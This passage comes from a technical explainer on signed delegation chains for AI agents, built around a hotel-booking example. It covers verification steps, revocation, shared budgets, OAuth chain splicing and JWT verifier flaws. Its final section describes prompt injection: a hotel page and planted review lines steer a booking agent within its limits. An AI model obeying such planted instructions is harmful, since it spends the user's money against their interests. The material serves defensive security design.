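| 5. Times and narrowing | The grants last until 11:00 and 09:50; the second allows only hotels, up to 400 euros instead of 900 |
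| 6. Constraints | The room is in Lisbon, from 3 to 6 March, and costs 360 euros in the platform's records |
| 7. Approval and revocation | Ben approved this hotel, price and grant until 09:40; there is no withdrawal on record |
| 8. Possession | The booking agent's key signed the proof, and its arguments match the request |
| 9. Repeats | The numbers in the proof and the approval are both new |
| 10. Action | The platform books the room, charges 360 euros and logs the decision |

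Suppose the hotel raises its price to 395 euros while the agent is waiting for Ben. The agent signs a new request for 395 euros and attaches Ben's approval for 360 euros. The first six steps still pass because 395 is below the planner's limit of 400. Step 7 fails because the prices differ. The platform should give this reason in its reply, so that the agent asks Ben again and nobody issues a wider grant, which would not help. A verifier that checked only for a recent signature from Ben would have accepted the request, even though it was for 35 euros more than he approved.

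### How long the checks take

Prakash measured AIP's chained tokens in March 2026, running each check 100 times. Depth 0 is a token that nobody has passed on.

| Depth | Size in Rust (bytes) | Check in Rust (ms) | Size in Python (bytes) | Check in Python (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.188 | 444 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 940 | 0.292 | 832 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 1,316 | 0.403 | 1,172 | 0.248 |
| 3 | 1,696 | 0.516 | 1,512 | 0.315 |
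| 4 | 2,072 | 0.625 | 1,856 | 0.379 |
| 5 | 2,448 | 0.745 | 2,196 | 0.447 |

Each hand-over adds about 0.11 milliseconds in Rust. At that rate, one processor core could check roughly 1,300 of the longest chains per second. Rust is usually the faster language, but Prakash explains that the Rust Biscuit library evaluates the rules more thoroughly. So the two sets of times don't measure quite the same work.

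Prakash also timed a complete task in which one agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, handed work to another. Over ten runs, the task took 2.75 seconds on average, of which AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086 per cent. Verification took 1.46 of those milliseconds, several times as long as either library needed for a single hand-over in the benchmark. Benchmarks tend to make software look faster than it is in practice because they repeat one operation many times in a row, so the higher figure is safer for planning.

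All these tests ran on one Apple computer, without a real network. They also omit some of the steps above, since AIP's software doesn't check revocation or record used requests. If several servers share a list of used numbers, checking that list over the network may take longer than checking every signature in the chain.

### What the 600 attack attempts show

Prakash tried six attacks 100 times each. AIP rejected all 600 attempts, a system using plain signed JWTs rejected 400 (67 per cent), and a system without signatures rejected none.

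| Attack | AIP | Plain signed JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool outside the permission | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating beyond the depth limit | Rejected | Accepted |
| Presenting an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Presenting a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Leaving the purpose of a delegation empty | Rejected | Accepted |
| Altering a character in the token | Rejected | Rejected |

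Prakash chose the attacks, so the percentages depend on that choice. Plain JWTs failed on depth and purpose because they have no rules about either. A fixed check nearly always gives the same answer on the same kind of input, so the repetitions add little and AIP in effect passed six tests. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone does not stop someone from replaying it before it expires. If the attacks had included 100 such replays, AIP would have rejected 600 of 700 attempts, or 86 per cent. The results are reasonable evidence that the software enforces AIP's own rules, but not that it would withstand an attacker who looked for gaps in them.

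### AgentCap and InterSAGE

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a policy engine between an agent and its tools. For each call, the agent states a purpose, and the engine issues a short-lived token if its rules allow the call. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A separate gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool.

An agent can pass its token to another agent in the same session. The gateway then checks every hand-over for validity and revocations, from the last agent back to the engine's original token. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds. The action and resource must stay the same at every hand-over, and only the budget, lifetime and remaining depth can shrink. For example, the planner could not turn a permission to search and book into one that only allowed searching.

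AgentCap mainly adds a check on where an argument came from. If a payment recipient's name appears only in a document that the policy marks as untrusted, the engine refuses the payment, even if the agent has permission to make payments. In the Lisbon case, hotel names normally come from search results, so the policy would have to trust the platform's own register of hotels but not the descriptions that hotels write. AgentCap can't detect a policy author's mistake about which source to trust.

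Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks that includes 949 cases with hidden malicious instructions. GPT-5.4 carried out the attacker's action in 33 per cent of these cases without AgentCap and in none with it. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 46 to 5 per cent. AgentCap also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed, by 7.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Each result comes from a single run, and the attacks were not adapted to AgentCap. In separate tests of delegation, the system rejected all nine attempts to widen a permission or reuse it in another session.

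AgentCap relies on a central policy engine. Every chain starts with the engine's key, and agents have to contact the engine for new permissions. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work. The booking company could use AgentCap to control its own agents, but the hotel platform would still need Ana's chain. Any verifier could copy AgentCap's logging, which creates the log entry in the same branch of code as the decision. This makes it harder for a programmer to add a new kind of refusal and forget to log it.

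*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers agents from different organisations and gives each one an identity card. The card binds together the agent's developer, code package, operator and deployment setting, with a separate signature for each. An attacker who takes over the operator's systems therefore can't claim a different developer or substitute other code on the card. Permissions narrow in four stages, from the developer to the operator, then to the GAR, a body that can endorse an agent's skills and tools, and finally to the running agent. A key protected by the operating system's kernel signs a record of what the agent does.

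These limits cover everything an agent may ever do, whereas Ana's grants cover one trip. A platform could check both, and refuse a booking if the agent's developer had never approved it for payments. InterSAGE's roots are less central than AgentCap's because each developer signs for its own agents and the design needs no shared ledger. However, the GAR could become a central authority if only one organisation ran it. The paper leaves proofs, speed tests and deployment results to later publications, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design works.

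### Chain splicing

OAuth token exchange also records the agents in a chain, but the parties to a hand-over don't sign the record. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a write-up sent to the IETF's OAuth working group in February 2026, explains how an agent could exploit the missing signatures to obtain a genuine token that records a false history.

To pass on a permission, an agent gives the server one token for the person and another for the agent that will act next. Suppose Alice has authorised agent X. In an unrelated task, Bob has authorised agent M, which brought in agent N. Agent X is malicious and obtains a credential for N, either from a log or because N cooperates. The attack then takes three steps:

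1. Agent X sends the server Alice's token together with N's credential.
2. The server checks each one separately and finds both genuine.
3. The server signs a new token, which records that N is acting for Alice and that X acted before it.

The server's signature protects the finished list, but neither X nor N signs the individual hop. In a chain like Ana's, X would have to sign a grant naming N's key, and N would have to sign the request, so a credential copied from a log would not be enough. If X and N were working together, X could still delegate to N, but X's signature would prove the delegation.

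Under the OAuth standard, services are to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as information. The write-up argues that companies will use the history of earlier agents anyway, for audits or to check whether a person was involved. The rule also gives little protection in this example because N, the agent that doesn't belong, is the current one. The write-up rates the weakness as critical for systems that rely on the history, but its analysis is based on the specification and doesn't include a test against a real server.

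Chiradeep (2026), who wrote the report, discussed possible fixes on the working group's mailing list. One participant suggested that Alice's token should name the agent that may use it next, so that the server could refuse all others. Chiradeep agreed but noted that X could first ask the server for a token naming N. The server would therefore have to check whether X may bring in N as well. It would also have to repeat this check whenever an agent renewed a token. Otherwise, an agent could keep renewing its access after Alice had withdrawn it.

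Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services replied that each server should assess these risks itself, since agents choose their helpers during a task and no single rule suits every case. He supported more security guidance but not new requirements. Chiradeep then asked only that the specifications name the attacks, because developers who had never heard of them would not check for them. Naming them would help even if the group never agreed on a fix.

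Several drafts would make the history harder to falsify. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a verifiable record of each delegation. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to preserve and check the list of agents, some of which reveal only part of the list. McGuinness's receipts would not stop the February attack by themselves, because the honest server that adds the false hop would also sign a receipt for it. The server still has to check that the two tokens belong together.

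### A valid permission with the wrong request

Signed permissions can have a similar mismatch. Bucci describes a deployment that signed the permission and the request separately. The booking agent would be open to the same attack if it used one key for all its customers. Suppose it signed a request to book a 280-euro Lisbon room for another customer, and an attacker sent that request to the platform with Ana's grants. If the signature covered only the request, every check would pass and Ana's firm would pay for the room.

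Niyikiza's proof guards against this by naming the last grant in the chain, but the March version names it by an identifier that the delegator chooses. A dishonest customer could copy the identifier from Ana's chain into a different grant, have the booking agent sign a request under that grant, and intercept the request. The signed request would then also match Ana's grant. Identifying the last grant by its hash would prevent this, as would using a new agent key for each task.

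### Repeated requests

An attacker who copies a complete request, including its proof, can send it again. Niyikiza recommends accepting a proof only within 30 seconds before or after its stated time, which leaves a window of about a minute. A repeated search does no harm, but a repeated booking could buy a second room, so the draft requires verifiers to remember the one-time numbers of requests with lasting effects.

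This takes little memory. A platform that receives 1,000 requests a second would need to keep at most about 60,000 numbers at a time. Sharing the list among servers is harder, because if ten servers kept separate lists, an attacker could use the same proof once on each. If the servers can't reach a shared list, they can continue to answer searches but should refuse bookings. If a crash erases the list, they should wait a minute before accepting bookings so that every earlier proof has expired.

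A proof meant for one company also must not work at another, but the March format doesn't name the service that should receive the proof. If two platforms accepted Ana's key and both called their tool `book`, each could accept a copy of the same request. This is another reason to use full tool names.

### Flaws in verifier software

Even a well-designed format is insecure if the software checks it badly. In 2015 the security researcher Tim McLean reported that several JWT libraries let the token specify which algorithm to use to verify it. Some accepted the value `none` and skipped the signature check. Others let an attacker forge tokens by making the library use a public key as the HMAC secret key. A verifier should keep its own list of permitted algorithms and check that each grant's algorithm suits the key.

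A later flaw was in Java's own signature check, which some token libraries relied on. Until Oracle fixed it in April 2022, Java versions 15 to 18 accepted an all-zero signature for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm. Those libraries therefore accepted forged signatures even if their own code was correct.

Services can also make their own mistakes. Microsoft's Entra ID identity service had a flaw, disclosed in 2025, in which tokens for acting on a user's behalf were sent inside an unsigned wrapper. One interface also failed to check that a token belonged to the organisation whose data it gave access to. The splicing write-up cited this as a precedent, but Lombardo pointed out that the causes were different, and Chiradeep conceded the point. The hotel platform would make the equivalent mistake if it accepted any registered root key for any account.

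### Rules that exhaust the verifier

Some rules take far longer to check than a signature does. Regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, can take exponential time on certain inputs, and recursive Datalog rules can also run for a long time. AIP limits this with three levels of rules. The simplest allows only four fixed kinds of check, the middle one forbids recursion, and the most powerful stops after 1,000 rounds of evaluation. Prakash recommends the simplest as the default, and it would cover most purchases.

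Comparing two grants can be slow as well. The March version of Niyikiza's draft allows several constraints on one argument, and the verifier has to pair each constraint in the parent with a different one in the child. The draft's sample method tries one pairing after another. With 12 constraints of the same type, it might have to try hundreds of millions of pairings (12! is about 479 million). A platform could use a faster matching method, which the draft permits, or more simply refuse more than three or four constraints on an argument.

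The verifier checks signatures first, so a stranger can't make it process rules that take a long time to evaluate, but a compromised booking agent could, because it can sign valid grants. The verifier therefore needs a time limit and should refuse any request that exceeds it.

### Clock errors

If a server's clock runs two minutes slow, new requests appear to come from the future and the server refuses them. It also treats grants as valid for two minutes after they expire, and a dishonest agent could backdate a proof to exploit this. The usual sign of a clock error is that one server refuses nearly every request while the others work normally.

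Clocks on the agents' side matter too, because Niyikiza's algorithm rejects any grant dated even slightly earlier than its parent. If the clock on Ana's device is 20 seconds ahead of the planner's and the planner delegates immediately, its grant will be dated earlier than Ana's, and the platform will refuse the chain even though every signature is valid. The planner can avoid this by waiting to sign until its own clock reaches the time on Ana's grant.

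### Negative tests

A builder should test the verifier with requests it should refuse. Each test starts with the valid 360-euro booking and changes one thing. The builder should sign the changed document again with any key an attacker might control. Otherwise, the signature check will stop every test and the later checks will never run. The builder should also confirm that the refusal came from the expected step, and run all the tests again after every software update.

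| Change to the valid booking | Step that should refuse it |
|---|---|
| The chain contains 1,000 correctly signed grants | Size and depth |
| The first grant comes from another customer's registered key | Root key |
| A grant gives its algorithm as `none` | Signatures |
| The second grant names Ana's grant for a different trip as its parent | Parent link |
| A stranger signs the second grant and encloses the matching public key | Holder match |
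| The second grant expires one minute after Ana's | Times |
| The planner's grant allows 1,200 euros, although the request is still for 360 | Narrowing |
| The booking agent, limited to 400 euros, adds a third grant for 600 | Narrowing |
| The request leaves out the price, gives it twice or adds an unlisted argument | Constraints |
| The request gives a price of 360 euros, but the platform's records show 520 | Constraints |
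| A grant contains a type of constraint that the verifier doesn't recognise | Constraints |
| A rule takes longer to evaluate than the time limit allows | Constraints |
| Ben approved a different hotel, price or grant | Approval |
| The rule requires two approvers, and Ben signs with both his old and new keys | Approval |
| Ana has withdrawn her grant | Revocation |
| The booking agent sends only Ana's grant and signs with its own key | Possession |
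| The proof belongs to a different grant with the same identifier | Possession |
| The proof is two minutes old | Possession |
| Two servers receive the same request at the same moment | Repeats; only one may accept it |
| The servers can't reach the shared list of used numbers | Repeats |

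## Withdrawing permissions and enforcing shared limits

Suppose that at 09:24, four minutes after the planner signed the booking agent's grant, Ana hears that someone has broken into the booking company. Anyone who has the agent's key can use the grant until it expires at 09:50. Ana can't invalidate any of the signatures, and she can't change the text because the planner has already signed it and the agent has its own copy.

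A grant for 400 euros also reads the same after the agent has spent 390 of them. Withdrawal and spending both happen after signing, so some party has to keep a current record of them, and the verifier has to check it. This is why every design in the earlier comparison of reachable servers needed a connection for revocation.

### Four ways to withdraw a grant

A delegator can issue short-lived grants and stop renewing them when something goes wrong. AIP relies on this, and Prakash prefers using tokens that last less than an hour to building a system for revoking them. An AIP identity document may point to a list of revoked keys, but no reference implementation enforces checking it. Short-lived grants require no extra server, but the delegator must stay online to renew them. If the planner signed five-minute grants, a half-hour job would take six of them, and the job would stop if the planner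 went offline.

A revocation list at the resource works faster. With zCaps, Ana sends the grant she wants to withdraw to an address at the hotel platform, which refuses it from then on. She has to reach only one server, the same one the booking agent must reach to make a booking. Zagidulin and Caballero note that every delegated zCap must have an expiry time, which limits how long the platform has to store a revocation. If customers revoked 1,000 half-hour grants a day, spread evenly, the platform would store at most about 21 revocations at a time. With one-year grants, it could store 365,000.

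This becomes laborious when many resources accept the same grant, because Ana would have to contact each of them. Under KYA-OS, each delegator instead publishes a status list, a string of bits with one for each grant. The delegator revokes a grant by flipping that grant's bit. The verifier checks the lists for every grant in the chain, starting from the root, and stops at the first revoked one. The verifier therefore depends on every delegator's server, so each organisation added to the chain makes an outage more likely, as with OAuth identity chaining.

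UCAN leaves each deployment to decide how revocations spread. One option is gossip, in which every server that learns of a revocation passes it on to others chosen at random. If each informed server told one other server per second, a revocation would typically reach all of 1,000 servers in about 20 seconds. Gossip doesn't depend on any single server staying up, but a server can't be sure it has received every revocation. If it receives none, there may have been none, or the messages may be stuck. To expose such gaps, each party that can revoke permissions could regularly send a signed count of the revocations it has issued.

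| Method | Who keeps the current record | What must be reachable | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Nobody; the delegator stops renewing | The delegator, at each renewal | Short tasks with a delegator that stays online |
| List at the resource | The resource | The resource | Grants for one resource |
| Status lists | Each delegator | Every delegator's list, or a recent copy | Grants that many resources accept |
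| Peer-to-peer spread | Every verifier | Enough peers to pass the news on | Groups without a dependable server |

### What a delay costs

If a grant has L minutes left when its delegator revokes it, and the verifier refreshes its list every R minutes, the grant keeps working for at most the smaller of L and R. Multiplying that time by the request rate gives the exposure. In the Lisbon case, L is 26 minutes, and the table assumes that a thief sends three requests a minute.

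| Arrangement | How long the grant can still work after 09:24 | Requests in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 30-minute grant, no revocation data | 26 minutes | 78 |
| The same grant, with a list refreshed every 5 minutes | At most 5 minutes | 15 |
| Five-minute grants that the planner stops renewing | 1 minute, until 09:25 | 3 |
| The platform checks its own list at every request | Until Ana's message arrives | Usually 0 or 1 |

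The third figure is partly luck, because if Ana had acted just after a renewal, the thief would have had almost the full five minutes, as with the refreshed list. Delays can also add up. If a delegator publishes its status list every five minutes and the verifier fetches it every five minutes, a revocation may take ten minutes to take effect, allowing 30 requests.

The number of requests matters less than what each one can do. A thief who runs 78 searches learns only some hotel prices. But a thief who makes bookings could spend up to 23,400 euros (78 × 300) in 26 minutes, or 4,500 euros in five minutes, because the price limit in the Lisbon grants applies to each booking separately and Ben sees only bookings above 300 euros. If the platform also kept a running total for the trip, the thief could not spend more than 900 euros in either case. For purchases, a builder should add that total before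 trying to shorten the refresh interval.

All these figures count from when Ana acts. If the thief began at 09:21, nine requests had gone through before she heard of the break-in, and no revocation method would have stopped them.

### Who may revoke, and which grants fall

Ana may not know that the booking agent exists, so she will often revoke the grant she signed herself. The platform must then also refuse the grant that the planner signed for the booking agent, because no valid grant connects it to Ana's key any longer. To do this, the platform must check whether each grant in the chain has been revoked. If it checks only the last one, the booking agent can continue to act.

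Under zCaps and UCAN, any party in the chain can revoke. Ana can withdraw the booking agent's grant and leave the planner's in place. The booking agent can also give up its own grant, which is useful if its operator suspects that someone has copied the key. KYA-OS forbids an agent from giving up its own grant, on the grounds that revocation requires authority from above. That restriction is hard to justify. A thief with the agent's key could revoke the grant, but this would do less harm than using it, and making the operator wait for the planner to revoke it gives the thief more time.

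Server-based systems handle chains less consistently. The OAuth standards do not require a server that revokes one token to revoke the tokens derived from it. In AAuth, revoking a mission or a parent agent's grant blocks new tokens, but a resource that has not received notice of the revocation accepts existing tokens until they expire. The August draft's examples include tokens that last an hour. With delegated SD-JWTs, the issuer of the original credential can revoke it and end every delegation beneath it, but a delegator in the middle of the chain cannot withdraw its own hop.

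What Ana should revoke depends on what went wrong. If someone steals the planner's key, she has to withdraw her own grant to the planner, because the thief could replace the booking agent's grant if only that one were withdrawn. If she gave the planner several grants, she must withdraw them all or have the platform refuse the planner's key wherever it appears. If the thief has Ana's key, her firm's administrator must remove that root key from the account, because there is no higher grant to withdraw. This ends every chain that starts from the key, so Ana has to sign the legitimate grants again with a new one.

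The platform must check a revocation message as carefully as a booking, or a stranger could cancel Ana's trip by sending one. Approvals also need checking, since Ben may change his mind before the agent books. AuthZEN's draft approval profile requires the decision service to look for a withdrawn approval when it makes its second decision. Neither kind of withdrawal gets the money back once the platform has booked the room, so Ana then has to rely on the hotel's cancellation terms.

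### Macaroon revocation at Fly.io

*Operationalizing Macaroons* describes the system at Fly.io, a cloud company that has used macaroons for a couple of years. Fly.io routinely revokes tokens because a token may need to stop working when a user logs out. If the token still works, the post calls it a "cosmetic logout".

Each Fly.io macaroon starts with a random number. The verifier looks this number up in a small database, which runs on isolated machines in the United States, Europe and Australia. To revoke a macaroon, Fly.io adds its number to a blacklist. Every narrower macaroon derived from it has the same number, so they all stop working at once. The method is simple, but it can't revoke one derived macaroon and leave the others working. If a user gave a partner a narrowed copy and later wanted to revoke it, blacklisting the number would also disable the user's own token.

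Fly.io's software stores the results of earlier token checks, because some of the servers are an ocean away from the database and querying it for every request would be slow. Stored results are enough to handle more than 98 per cent of verification requests. A token may be revoked after its result is stored, so the software regularly checks the database for recent revocations and deletes the results they affect. It can keep using stored results if it briefly loses contact with the database, but after a set time it deletes them all, and requests are refused until it can verify tokens at the database again.

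The database takes up a couple of dozen megabytes, most of it revocation records, and the token system had needed no emergency intervention for over a year. This is good evidence that revocation can work at scale inside one company. It is weaker evidence for a chain that crosses several companies, because Fly.io runs both the database and the services that consult it. The post also omits the polling interval and the cut-off time, which are needed to calculate the exposure.

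Fly.io usually removes the expiry time from tokens that running programs use, because a program may run indefinitely. It can restrict such a token to one machine, so a copy is useless elsewhere. But the token keeps working on that machine until somebody revokes it.

### When the verifier can't reach the record

Even on a working network, a revocation and a request can be in transit at the same time. Bucci calls this race unavoidable, but the platform can settle it consistently by checking the list and recording the booking in one indivisible step. Whichever message the platform processes first then takes effect, and the log records the order.

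A longer interruption is harder to handle. Suppose the platform has servers in Frankfurt and Dublin, and the connection between them fails just after Ana's revocation reaches Frankfurt. Dublin can refuse every agent, including the honest ones (failing closed), or keep serving agents and risk accepting a withdrawn grant (failing open). Zagidulin and Caballero list revocation during a network split as an open problem for every design they surveyed.

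According to Bucci, most systems fail open, but refusal should be the default here, as it is for unanswered approvals. KYA-OS fails closed, treating an unreachable, malformed or unsigned status list as a revocation. Jacob and Hartenstein, who study access control over unreliable networks, point out that when a system fails closed, an outage can lock out authorised people, including those who need access to repair the network.

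A calculation based on averages can make failing open look better than it is. Suppose one request in 10,000 uses a revoked grant, a fraudulent booking costs 360 euros, and refusing an honest one costs 5 euros in lost time. Failing open then costs an average of 3.6 cents per request, far less than refusing. But a thief who knows that the platform fails open has a reason to cause an outage, for example by flooding the list's server with traffic, and would then make as many bookings as possible, so the one-in-10,000 figure would no longer apply.

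The platform can limit this risk by setting a separate time limit for each kind of request. It could let searches continue for an hour on its last copy of the list, allow free holds for 15 minutes, and refuse paid bookings as soon as its copy is out of date. These limits should be part of the verifier's settings. Otherwise a programmer handling a network error will choose between failing open and failing closed, perhaps without realising it.

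A builder should measure how revocation behaves in practice:

- Revoke a harmless test grant, keep using it at every server, and record when the last server refuses it. The result often exceeds the configured interval because several stores of old data lie between the delegator and the verifier.
- Block access to the list and confirm that searches and bookings behave as intended.
- Give the verifier an old but correctly signed copy of the list. It should reject any copy older than the one it already has, or an attacker could undo a revocation by replaying last week's list.

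### Three agents and one budget

Suppose the planner divides the trip among three agents and lets each spend 400 euros. Ana's limit is 900 euros, so each grant is narrower than its parent and every chain passes the subset rule. But together the agents can spend 1,200 euros, because the rule compares each grant only with its parent, not with the other grants at the same level.

AIP has this gap by design. Prakash describes its budgets as ceilings for each token, not running balances. The verifier checks that the declared budget isn't negative, and the software running the agents has to control the total. In Prakash's example, an orchestrating agent with 5 dollars passes 50 cents to a research agent. The orchestrating agent could sign 20 such grants, worth 10 dollars in all, and each would be valid. Bucci describes the wider problem that a party with several grants may combine them to do more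 than any one of them was meant to allow.

**Dividing the budget in advance** is the only method that works without a shared record. If the planner gives each of three agents a total limit of 300 euros, the three can't spend more than 900 euros between them, provided that something enforces each agent's limit. But none of them can then book the 360-euro room, even if the others have spent nothing. The planner could hold some money back for such cases, but it can't safely reassign an agent's unspent money until the agent's grant has expired or the platform has confirmed that the grant is revoked. The planner must also divide the budget correctly, because the platform checks each chain separately and wouldn't detect that three grants of 400 euros exceeded the budget.

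**A counter at the resource** prevents this mistake. The platform keeps a running total for each grant with a spending limit. A booking must fit within what remains under every grant in its chain. If one agent spends 360 euros and another 400, both with Ben's approval, the total under Ana's grant is 760 euros. The third agent can then spend only 140 euros, although its own grant allows 400.

The counter needs careful design:

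- The platform must check and update the total in one indivisible step, as it does with one-time numbers.
- The total has to follow Ana's budget. If the platform counted only against the last grant in the chain, an agent could reset its total by signing a new grant for another key it controls. If Ana renews her own grant during the trip, the new one should refer to the same budget, or she will have authorised another 900 euros.
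- A cancelled booking should restore the budget only after the hotel has returned the money.

Several servers can share a counter without contacting one another for every booking. The platform could assign 500 euros of Ana's budget to the Frankfurt server and 400 to the Dublin server, and let them transfer unused amounts while they are connected. During a network split, each server could approve bookings only up to its own share, so the total could never exceed 900 euros. Dublin might refuse a booking that Ana could afford, but that is safer than letting her budget be exceeded.

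A counter at the hotel platform doesn't count flights that Ana's agents buy from an airline. If all the payments go through one bank, the bank can enforce the total by issuing a card with a 900-euro limit. This would be the easiest solution for many firms, and it adds no new authority because the bank already controls the account.

**A shared ledger** can enforce a total spending limit without relying on one bank. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and it can run programs, called smart contracts, that release money only under set conditions. MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, publishes contracts for this kind of delegation. The delegator signs a grant outside the blockchain, and its holder can sign a narrower one for the next agent. When an agent spends, the contract checks every grant in the chain and updates the running total for each one with a spending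 limit. If three agents each had a grant for 400 euros under Ana's 900-euro limit, the contract would block any payment that took their combined spending above 900. Ana could also revoke a grant by recording the withdrawal on the blockchain.

The contract controls only the funds that agents spend through it, so it couldn't stop the hotel platform from charging the firm's ordinary card. Each payment may take seconds or minutes to settle and usually incurs a fee. On most blockchains, anyone can see the amounts. An on-chain limit makes sense when agents already pay in digital currency and the parties can't agree on a bank, but it would be expensive to use one just to count hotel bookings.

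| Method | Can the three agents exceed 900 euros? | Does it need a connection to a shared record? | Does it cover several resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling in each token | Yes | No | No |
| Dividing the budget in advance | Only if the planner miscalculates or nobody enforces the shares | No | Yes, if each share is for one resource |
| A counter at the resource | No | Yes, though servers can hold shares | No |
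| One bank or card issuer | No | Yes | Yes, for payments through that bank |
| A smart contract | No | Yes | Yes, for payments through that contract |

### When peers change permissions at the same time

The hotel platform can settle most conflicts by processing messages in the order they arrive. Local-first software has no central platform to do this. Every device has its own copy of a shared document, people can edit offline, and the copies merge when the devices reconnect. The list of people who may edit has to be replicated in the same way. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and Local-First Access Control* that this list must also withstand malicious changes.

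Suppose Ana removes Dev from a shared plan for the trip. Each change to the plan contains hashes of the changes its author had already seen. Dev can leave Ana's removal out of a new edit, so the edit seems to come from a device that had not yet received it. Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein (2026) prevent this in *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* by applying a revocation to every use of the permission that comes later or appears simultaneous. The rule also cancels honest edits that Dev made offline, because other devices can't distinguish them from backdated ones.

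A revocation can restore an edit that an earlier revocation cancelled. Suppose a removal by Ana cancels one of Dev's edits. Ben, who has seen the edit but not the removal, withdraws Ana's right to remove people. His change cancels the removal, so Dev's edit becomes valid again. Devices that receive these changes in different orders disagree for a while, but they reach the same result once they all have the same changes.

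That is acceptable for a document, where software can hide a paragraph and restore it later. It would be a poor way to control payments, because a hotel might receive money under a permission that later turns out to have been invalid. A chain that leads to a purchase therefore needs one place to put requests and revocations in order, and the resource is the natural choice.

Jacob and colleagues used a program-checking tool to prove their safety rules for three simplified systems. The first fixes all permissions when the group starts, the second can only add permissions, and the third can only remove them. In the third, only the group's creator can revoke permissions, so two people can never remove each other. As of April 2026, a proof for a system that both grants and revokes permissions was still future work, and Keyhive and Matrix, two larger systems of this kind, had no verified implementations.

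### Keyhive

*Welcome to the Keyhive*, from the research lab Ink & Switch, describes a design for shared documents with no central authorisation server. Each document has a public key and delegates control of itself to the keys of people, devices or groups. Ordinary signed chains work offline but carry no shared history of later changes. Keyhive adds a replicated record of grants and revocations, so devices can work separately and still arrive at the same permissions when they reconnect. Ink & Switch calls these permissions convergent capabilities.

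No server controls access to the documents, so Keyhive encrypts them. Someone who already has a document and its key can keep reading that copy after losing access, so revocation protects only later changes. Keyhive therefore also controls who may download the encrypted data, so that a stranger who gets a leaked key but lacks download permission has nothing to decrypt.

Automerge, the document-sharing project that uses Keyhive, offers a software library that was still in alpha when its guide was written. By default, a connected device asks for membership changes every two seconds, compared with every 20 seconds in the Lisbon calculation, but a device that is offline for a week may accept a removed member's edits all week. According to the guide, the older command for creating a document still works, but without warning it creates one with no encryption or access control, so there is no membership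 to revoke.

### Two administrators who remove each other

Ink & Switch leaves one problem open. Suppose a document has only two administrators, Ana and Ben, and each removes the other before receiving the other's change. One of them may be an attacker, but both changes have valid signatures and neither came first. Every device has to resolve the conflict by the same rule, and a dishonest administrator can exploit each of the obvious rules.

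| Rule | Result for Ana and Ben | How a dishonest administrator could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Both removals count | The document has no administrator | Give up one account to remove an honest colleague |
| Neither removal counts | Both stay | Answer any removal with a backdated one |
| The more senior person wins | Ana stays if she joined first | If senior, backdate a removal of whoever removed them |
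| Only a higher rank can remove a lower one | Neither can remove the other | Take over an account at the top |
| Two of three administrators must agree | Neither can act alone | Win over or impersonate a second administrator |

Software by Caudill uses seniority, tracing all authority back to a team's founder, but still allows the team to remove the founder. However, a removed founder could retaliate by backdating a removal, and the seniority rule would put that removal first.

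Groups that are large enough do better to require two of three administrators to sign a removal. Any two pairs chosen from three people share a member, so conflicting removals can occur only if somebody signs both, and the signatures would identify that person. However, a group can't quickly remove an attacker while one of its honest administrators is away.

### Matrix's 2025 fixes

Matrix is a messaging network whose servers belong to many organisations, including parts of the French government and the German health service. Each chat room's settings are copied across servers. robin.town's *The Magic of Distributed Access Control* explains that these settings include the rules on who may change them, and that a fixed procedure merges copies that have diverged. A flaw in that procedure can therefore change people's permissions without anyone deciding to.

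Matrix Conference's *Improving the security of the federation protocol* (2025) calls one such failure a state reset, an unintended rollback of a room's settings. This could restore a permission that an administrator had withdrawn. The problem is most serious on the public network, where any server might be hostile. On 11 August 2025, after months of confidential work, the developers of Matrix's server software released coordinated fixes for two high-severity protocol flaws.

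The fixes introduced a new set of room rules, version 12, with three main changes. When copies disagree, the merging procedure now starts from an empty set of settings and replays more of the disputed history, instead of first trusting the settings the copies share. A room's identifier is now a hash of the event that created it, so nobody can attach a false beginning to an existing room. The room's creator now permanently outranks everyone else. Jacob and colleagues argue that formal verification during the standard's development could have caught the faulty merging rules earlier.

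The third change also lets a room's creator settle disputes between administrators. Matrix gives each member a numerical rank, and members can demote only those below them, so two administrators of equal rank can't remove each other. The creator can now always demote either one. But if an attacker takes over the creator's account, nobody in the room has a high enough rank to demote it, and the other members have to start a new room.

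## Misuse that a valid permission does not prevent

An agent can do harm without forging a signature or exceeding a limit. For example, Ana can end up in the wrong hotel even if the hotel platform enforces every limit and receives every revocation in time. *AI Identity* points out that a language model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that shows which agent is acting can't guarantee what that agent will do.

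### A worse hotel within the limits

Suppose the booking agent finds two rooms for Ana's dates. One costs 240 euros, is next to the client's office and comes with free cancellation. The other costs 295 euros, is an hour away and is non-refundable. On its page, the second hotel tells AI agents that business travellers must stay there. The agent takes this as an instruction and books the second room.

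Every check passes because the booking is for Lisbon on the right dates, 295 euros is below the 400-euro limit, and Ben's approval isn't needed below 300 euros. Bucci calls this "confused deputy 2.0" because the attacker uses the meaning of a text to misdirect the agent's authority, without breaking any access rule.

*AgentSentry* (2026) describes a similar test case. A user asks for the highest-rated hotels in Paris and London within a daily budget of $500. A line planted in the hotel reviews makes the agent urge the user, in its final answer, to visit one particular hotel. The agent calls the same tools as it would without the attack, so a log of its tool calls shows nothing unusual.

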